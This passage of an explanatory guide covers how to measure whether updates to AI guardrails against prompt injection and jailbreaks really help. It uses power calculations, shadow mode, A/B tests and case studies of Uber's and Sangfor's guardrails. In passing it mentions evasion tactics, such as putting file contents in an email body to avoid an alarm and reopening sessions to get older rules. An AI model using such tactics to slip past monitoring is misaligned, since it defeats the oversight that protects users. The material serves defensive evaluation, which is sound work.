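| Tasks per instruction | Instructions to detect a 5-point change | Episodes per version | Instructions to detect a 10-point change |
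|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 391 | 391 | 98 |
| 5 | 172 | 860 | 43 |
| 20 | 131 | 2,620 | 33 |

Planting each instruction in 20 tasks is wasteful if instructions are easy to obtain. With five tasks per instruction, the team needs 41 more instructions but a third as many episodes. With one task, it runs the fewest episodes but needs 391 different instructions, and inventing those may cost more than running the assistant.

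The plan depends on accurate estimates. If ρ is really 0.5, the test needs about 205 instructions instead of 131. Because the pilot is small, it is sensible to plan for a higher correlation than it suggests.

Extra runs can help much more on ordinary benchmarks than they do here. In one of Miller's examples, taking ten answers instead of one to each of 198 independent questions reduces the minimum detectable change from 13.2 points to 7.5. Kaplan also found that most of the noise came from the models' own randomness. A pilot that runs each episode two or three times will show whether the team should spend its budget on more runs or on more instructions.

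### Setting margins for security and utility

Before the test, the team should write down how large an improvement it requires and how much legitimate work it would give up for it. For example, it might accept the update only if

- the whole 90% interval for the change in ASR lies below −5 points, and
- the whole 90% interval for the change in utility lies above −3 points.

Each condition concerns only one end of an interval, so a 90% interval leaves a 5% risk of error at that end. On the unseen instructions, the 90% interval for the change in ASR runs from about −13 to +8 points, so the update fails the first condition. The rules could still help against unfamiliar attacks, because a fall of 10 points is still possible.

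For the second condition, suppose the team runs 200 independent legitimate requests under both versions. The assistant completes 186 under the old rules and 180 under the new. Ten requests that it used to complete now fail, and four that used to fail now succeed. The 90% interval for the change runs from −6.1 to +0.1 points. The loss may well be twice what the team was willing to accept, so the update fails this condition too. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.18, which the team could report as "no significant loss of utility", but that result doesn't rule out a loss this large.

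A rule that requires only "no significant loss" is easier to pass with a small test. With 20 legitimate requests, an update could block five that the assistant used to complete, a quarter of the work, and still pass with a p-value of 0.0625. Under the margin rule, a small test fails because its interval is too wide, so the team has a reason to collect more data. If the update causes no real loss and about 7% of requests change outcome by chance, the team needs about 480 requests for an 80% chance of showing that the loss is below 3 points.

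In Kaplan's experiments, a model refused 87% of a set of 35 harmful requests before fine-tuning on correct medical advice and 79% after. The difference was within the noise, but with so few requests, the smallest change the test could reliably detect was roughly 11 to 23 points. The test therefore can't show that fine-tuning left the model's refusals intact.

Requiring both conditions makes a good update more likely to fail, but it doesn't increase the risk of accepting a bad one, since a bad update also has to pass both. If each test has an 80% chance of passing a good update and the two are independent, the chance of passing both is 64%. With 90% each, it is 81%. The team has to account for this when choosing how many instructions and legitimate requests to include.

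### Choosing among many candidates

These calculations assume that the team chose one update before the test. If the team tests 20 candidates and none is better than the old rules, each still has a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly better. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one appears significantly better is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%.

The best candidate's score is also exaggerated. The earlier example of 20 equally good candidates produced a false improvement of 4 or 5 points, but it treated the 240 episodes as independent. With a standard error of 5.9 points, the best of 20 useless candidates would appear to lower the ASR by about 11 points. The real figure would be smaller, because the candidates all face the same instructions and the team compares them with the same run of the old rules, so their errors are correlated.

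The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance limit by the number of candidates, so each of the 20 needs a p-value below 0.0025. Arawjo warns that this is too strict when the candidates share test items. Even a correction that controls false alarms well doesn't remove the exaggeration from the winner's score.

Testing the winner again, alone, on the held-out instructions solves both problems. In a preliminary run, Kaplan measured seven kinds of behaviour and found the clearest changes in two. On one of these, self-interest, fine-tuning on harmful advice had lowered the share of well-behaved answers by about 18 percentage points. Because the choice of these two depended on the results, Kaplan wrote new questions for both and measured again. This time, the share of well-behaved answers on self-interest fell by 12 points. The difference between the two estimates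 could be chance, since the interval for the first ran from about 7 to 30 points, but one should expect a smaller second estimate after picking the largest of several noisy results.

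## Judging an update from live traffic

Suppose the office assistant's team releases new rules, and the company records 60 successful attacks in the four weeks before the release and 24 in the four weeks after.

Live traffic can reveal problems that a test set misses, because it includes legitimate requests that nobody thought to write down and attacks that nobody has collected. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) gives a small example of this with a checker that looks for signs of fabricated content in a running agent's output. In offline tests, the checker caught all six faults and raised no false alarms on four harmless cases. On its first run with production data, it flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources repeat for good reason. If the checker had been in force, that false alarm would have recurred every day.

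The fall from 60 to 24 is much weaker evidence, because the number of recorded successes depends on three things:

recorded successes = attacks × chance of success × chance of detection.

The company sees only the product, and very different changes can produce the same fall:

| | Attacks | Chance of success | Chance of detection | Recorded successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 2,000 | 5% | 60% | 60 |
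| After, if the rules work | 2,000 | 2% | 60% | 24 |
| After, if a campaign has ended | 800 | 5% | 60% | 24 |
| After, if detection has got worse | 2,000 | 5% | 24% | 24 |

Attack campaigns often end on their own. If the team wrote the new rules in response to a spike in attacks, the number of attacks would probably have fallen even without the rules, because of regression to the mean.

The share of attacks that succeed can fall even when an update has no effect, because the mix of attackers also changes. If skilled attackers succeed 20% of the time and the rest 2%, the overall rate drops from 5.6% to 2.9% when the skilled attackers' share of attacks falls from a fifth to a twentieth, even with the same rules.

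Detection can also get worse with age. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, trained a jailbreak detector on one month of data from 2023 and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. With 1,000 jailbreaks a month, the number detected would fall from 998 to 945, which looks like a slight improvement, while the number missed would rise from 2 to 55. (Part of the dataset simulates traffic by drawing jailbreaks according to their votes on a sharing website, so these aren't exact rates for any real service.)

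The update may also affect which attacks the team detects. Suppose the office assistant's alarm goes off when a file is sent to an unknown address, and the new rules block such files. Attackers may then ask for the file's contents in the body of an email instead, which sets off no alarm. The team should therefore keep its alarms unchanged during the comparison and have people check a random sample of sessions from both periods, including sessions without an alarm.

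### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the system runs both the old and new rules on the same live requests but enforces only one version's decisions. Because the requests are the same, a change in the mix of attacks can't explain a difference between the two versions' results.

Running new rules alongside the old ones on live traffic is easy for a filter that allows or blocks each request. If the rules are instructions in an agent's prompt, the team has to run a second copy of the agent without sending its emails. Once the two copies take different actions, the second is working in a situation that never happened.

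Even with a filter, shadow mode can't show what would have happened after a block. If the old rules let through an attacker's message that the new rules would have stopped, the attacker has no reason to reword it. A block might also have led the agent to look for another way to finish its task. Later messages in a conversation depend on the decision that took effect, so the fairest comparison uses only the first disagreement between the old and new rules in each conversation.

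Shadow mode is good at measuring refusals and cost. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran a new jailbreak filter in shadow mode behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 and found that it would have refused 0.05% of queries. That is 87% lower than the 0.38% they cite from an earlier paper, but only about a third lower than the 0.073% they report for a previous-generation system. Running both filters in shadow mode during the same month would have given a cleaner comparison.

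The refusal rate doesn't measure how many jailbreaks the filter would stop. To test that, Cunningham and colleagues had people attack the filter for an estimated 1,736 hours. In about 198,000 attempts, the attackers found one serious vulnerability.

A shadow period without alerts is also easy to overrate. The checker in *Mechanizing the User's Eye* flagged nothing for 26 days after its developers fixed the star-rating fault. If days are independent, that result is compatible with a false alarm on up to about one day in eight. It also provides no evidence that the checker would catch a real fault.

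### How Uber checks a new policy

Uber's Persona Guardrail compares each message with a list of the agent's intended uses. Before every policy change, developers run the new policy in shadow mode on a sample of live traffic and examine where its decisions differ from those of the active policy. Pal and colleagues treat these disagreements as leads to investigate rather than as errors, since either policy could be right.

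To label live examples, Uber gives a stronger model the interaction and the agent's permitted functions, but not the guardrail's decision. Independent reviewers then check every case where this model and the guardrail disagree. They also check a sample of the cases where the two agree, because reviewing only disagreements would overlook attacks that both missed.

An invented shadow run shows why agreements matter. The office assistant's old and new filters both rule on 100,000 requests:

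| | New filter allows | New filter blocks |
|---|---|---|
| **Old filter allows** | 99,000 | 300 |
| **Old filter blocks** | 100 | 600 |

People check all 400 disagreements. Of the 300 requests that only the new filter blocks, 120 are attacks. Of the 100 that only the old filter blocks, 20 are attacks. The new filter therefore stops 100 more attacks than the old one, but also blocks 100 more legitimate requests (180 against 80). The team can calculate both differences from the disagreements alone, as in McNemar's test.

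The requests on which the old and new filters disagree aren't enough to show how many attacks still get through. On those requests alone, the new filter seems to catch 120 of 140 attacks, or 86%. Suppose people also check 2,000 of the 99,000 requests that both filters allowed and find four attacks. At that rate, both filters missed about 198 attacks. If 540 of the 600 requests that both blocked were attacks, there were 878 attacks in all, and the new filter caught 660, or 75%. Because the estimate of 198 is based on only four attacks, the number that both missed could be anywhere from about 50 to 500.

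Before a policy enters shadow mode at Uber, it must meet fixed thresholds for security, usefulness, reliability and speed on the held-out examples, and a person must approve it. If it passes shadow mode, Uber enforces it on a limited scale before making it the active policy. The policy does not change between these stages. If something gets worse, Uber stops the release and keeps or restores the old version. Pal and colleagues publish the target for speed but not the thresholds for errors.

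Pal and colleagues report that in production the guardrail wrongly blocks less than 1% and wrongly allows less than 2%, across various agents. These figures describe the current system and can't show that any update improved it, because they come without earlier figures for comparison, sample sizes or intervals. The guardrail also rejects 2.1% of prompts without judging them because they are too long for it, and Pal and colleagues don't say whether the error rates include those prompts.

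### Random assignment

To learn how attackers and agents behave after a block, the team has to enforce both the old and new rules. It can randomly assign accounts to one set or the other and compare success rates over the same weeks. Outside events then affect both groups equally, and attackers can respond to the rules applied to them.

The comparison assumes that the result for one account doesn't depend on which rules other accounts have. Attackers can break this assumption by moving. Suppose each half of the accounts normally receives 1,000 attacks, of which 5% succeed, and the new rules lower the rate to 3%. If 600 attackers leave the protected half for the other one, the results are:

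- new rules: 400 attacks, 12 successes
- old rules: 1,600 attacks, 80 successes

The protected half has 85% fewer successes than the unprotected half, but the total has fallen only from 100 to 92. Releasing the rules to everyone would reduce it to 60. The success rates, 3% with the rules and 5% without, are still correct here, but they would also be misleading if the attackers who moved were more skilled than those who stayed.

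Assigning rules by session instead of by account makes it easier for an attacker to get the old rules, because they can keep opening new sessions until one has them. This affects tests of prompt injection less than tests of jailbreaking, since someone who sends a malicious email usually can't tell which rules the recipient's assistant follows. But if the same email goes to a whole department, the results from its accounts aren't independent, so the team should assign the same rules to everyone in a department or customer company.

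One way to check whether accounts with and without the new rules affect each other is to raise the share that get the rules in steps. If the difference between the groups grows as the share rises, this may be happening. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (2022) develops statistical tests for such effects, using an experiment at LinkedIn as an example.

Random assignment also needs many attacks. Detecting a fall in the attack success rate from 5% to 3% with 80% power takes about 1,500 independent attacks in each group. The company must be equally able to spot successful attacks in both groups.

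### Staggered release

Many companies release an update to one region or group of customers before the others. The customers still waiting can serve as a comparison group, even if nobody chose them at random.

Suppose attack success falls from 2.0% to 1.0% where the company has released the new rules, and from 2.0% to 1.1% where it hasn't. A difference-in-differences estimate subtracts the second change from the first:

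(1.0 − 2.0) − (1.1 − 2.0) = −0.1 percentage points.

A simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed a fall of 1.0 point to the update, ten times the 0.1-point estimate. Even that smaller estimate is uncertain, since its 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to +0.4 points when each of the four percentages is based on 10,000 independent attacks.

The estimate is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the update. That is doubtful if the company protected its worst-hit customers first, because their attack rate was likely to fall anyway. The scale matters too. If the attack success rate halves in both groups for outside reasons, from 4% to 2% in one and from 2% to 1% in the other, the calculation gives a 1-point effect for an update that did nothing. The team should check whether the two groups moved together in the months before the release. Releasing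 the update to groups in random order makes the assumption much safer, but attackers can still move to the customers who are waiting.

A comparison group can also reveal a benefit that a simple before-and-after test would miss. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency ran Google advertisements warning people that it is illegal to hire someone to knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that such attacks on British targets stayed level during the campaign while attacks on other countries kept rising. Judged by the British figures alone, the advertisements would have appeared to have no effect.

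### A long series before and after

If everyone gets the update at once, the best remaining option is a long record from both sides of the release. An interrupted time series fits a line to the weeks before the release and estimates how the later weeks depart from it:

expected rate in week t = a + b·t + c·A + d·A·(t − T).

Here T is the week of release, and A is 0 before that week and 1 from then on. The immediate jump is c, and the change in slope is d. Unlike a comparison of two averages, this model separates an existing decline from the effect of the update.

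Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, recommend the design for changes with a clear starting date and say analysts should decide beforehand what form the effect should take. Otherwise someone can look at the graph and choose whichever jump or slope makes the update look best. They also warn that counts from neighbouring weeks tend to be similar and that counts can vary more than simple models assume. Attacks that come in campaigns would cause both problems.

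It may be hard to tell when an update took effect. The company gateway in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) records the version of a policy that an administrator has saved separately from the version in force, and only the date a version came into force is useful for a before-and-after test. A defence that rewrites its rules every few days has no single starting date.

As with all before-and-after comparisons, the main weakness is that something else, such as the model or the alarm, may change at the same time as the update. Adding a comparison series helps. *Are We in Control?* (Manca, Mackay and Lewsey, 2026) uses simulations to compare four ways of using one, including analysing the difference between the two series.

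Vu and colleagues' main study shows how much the length of the measurement series matters. In December 2022, police seized 49 web domains belonging to services that sell flooding attacks. Global attack volume fell by 20–40%, but the effect lasted at most about six weeks. Over half of the seized sites returned, with a median delay of one day. A second wave of seizures in May 2023 had little visible effect. Someone who compared only the months on either side of the first wave would have wrongly concluded that its effect was lasting.

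Police usually time these operations for Christmas, when such attacks increase, so an ordinary January decline could look like an effect of the operation. However, the statistically significant fall was in the type of attack commonly attributed to these services, which is some evidence that the decline wasn't just seasonal. The office assistant's team could similarly check whether its update reduced only the attacks it was written to stop.

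### Sangfor's self-updating guardrail

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a guardrail that the Chinese security company Sangfor has updated in production since April 2026. The guardrail is a small language model that labels requests and replies as harmful or harmless.

An update begins when Sangfor's security staff confirm a new kind of failure and supply at least 30 examples. Other language models then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples. The system keeps every example that the current guardrail gets wrong or is unsure about, plus some of the rest. It then retrains the guardrail from its base model on everything kept so far. The new version goes into service if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. Otherwise, it gets corrective training or new data. A round takes 16 to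 24 hours, including about two hours of human work.

The score is F1, here the harmonic mean of the share of harmful cases flagged and the share of flagged cases that are harmful. The paper follows six threats through six successive updates:

| New threat | F1 before its update | F1 after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| False claims about territory | 24.6 | 99.0 |
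| Dangerous safety advice | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Requests disguised as equations | 68.7 | 97.0 |

These results make it unlikely that retraining in general caused the improvement. Each threat's score jumped when its own training data was added, much as in a staggered release. For instance, the gambling update raised the gambling score by 38.6 points, while the scores for role-play and equations, which had not yet had their own updates, rose by 0.3 and 1.9.

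It is harder to say how far the gains apply to live traffic. Ming and colleagues built the six test sets from harmful cases that the original guardrail had let through and harmless ones it had wrongly flagged, plus some harmless cases written by staff. Testing on the old version's mistakes favours any new version. Yet the original guardrail caught 97.4% of the harmful role-play cases, so that set can't consist only of attacks it missed, and Ming and colleagues don't explain where the others came from. They kept the 30 or more starting examples out of the tests, but they don't say whether they also kept out other attacks from the same campaigns or customers.

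The scores also appear to have been used to decide whether a version could be released. If so, every released version had to score at least 95, and the final column partly reflects that rule.

Three further test sets are based on published jailbreak methods rather than cases selected from Sangfor's own traffic. They contain only harmful cases, so the share of attacks missed can be calculated from F1. That share fell from 40% to 11% for classical Chinese, from 20% to 4% for role-play and from 37% to 14% for disguised logic. The improvement is still large, but about one in seven disguised-logic attacks gets through.

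F1 also depends on how common attacks are. After its update, the guardrail caught 98.9% of the harmful gambling cases and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the harmless ones, in a test set where nearly half the cases were harmful. If one live request in 1,000 were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, about 15 of every 16 flags would be false alarms. The real share is probably lower, because the harmless test cases were deliberately similar to the attacks, but Ming and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for live traffic.

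The paper reports that the system "closed" 14 of 15 new threats between April and June 2026, meaning that a new version passed the release test. Attempts to close the fifteenth, an attack in a language with little training data, failed twice, and it went to the security staff. The paper doesn't count successful live attacks before and after the updates, and a fall in that count could also mean that attackers had moved on. Sangfor finds some threats by looking for traffic unlike the guardrail's training data. Once an update adds a threat to that data, the threat no longer looks unusual, so fewer alerts about gambling would be expected after the gambling update whether or not the guardrail had improved.

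Sangfor could get better evidence by running each old version for a month after its replacement, recording its decisions without enforcing them. Staff would check the cases where the two versions disagreed and a sample of those where they agreed, without knowing which version made which decision. Releasing the next update to customers in random order would then show whether attackers who encounter the new version give up, adapt or go elsewhere.
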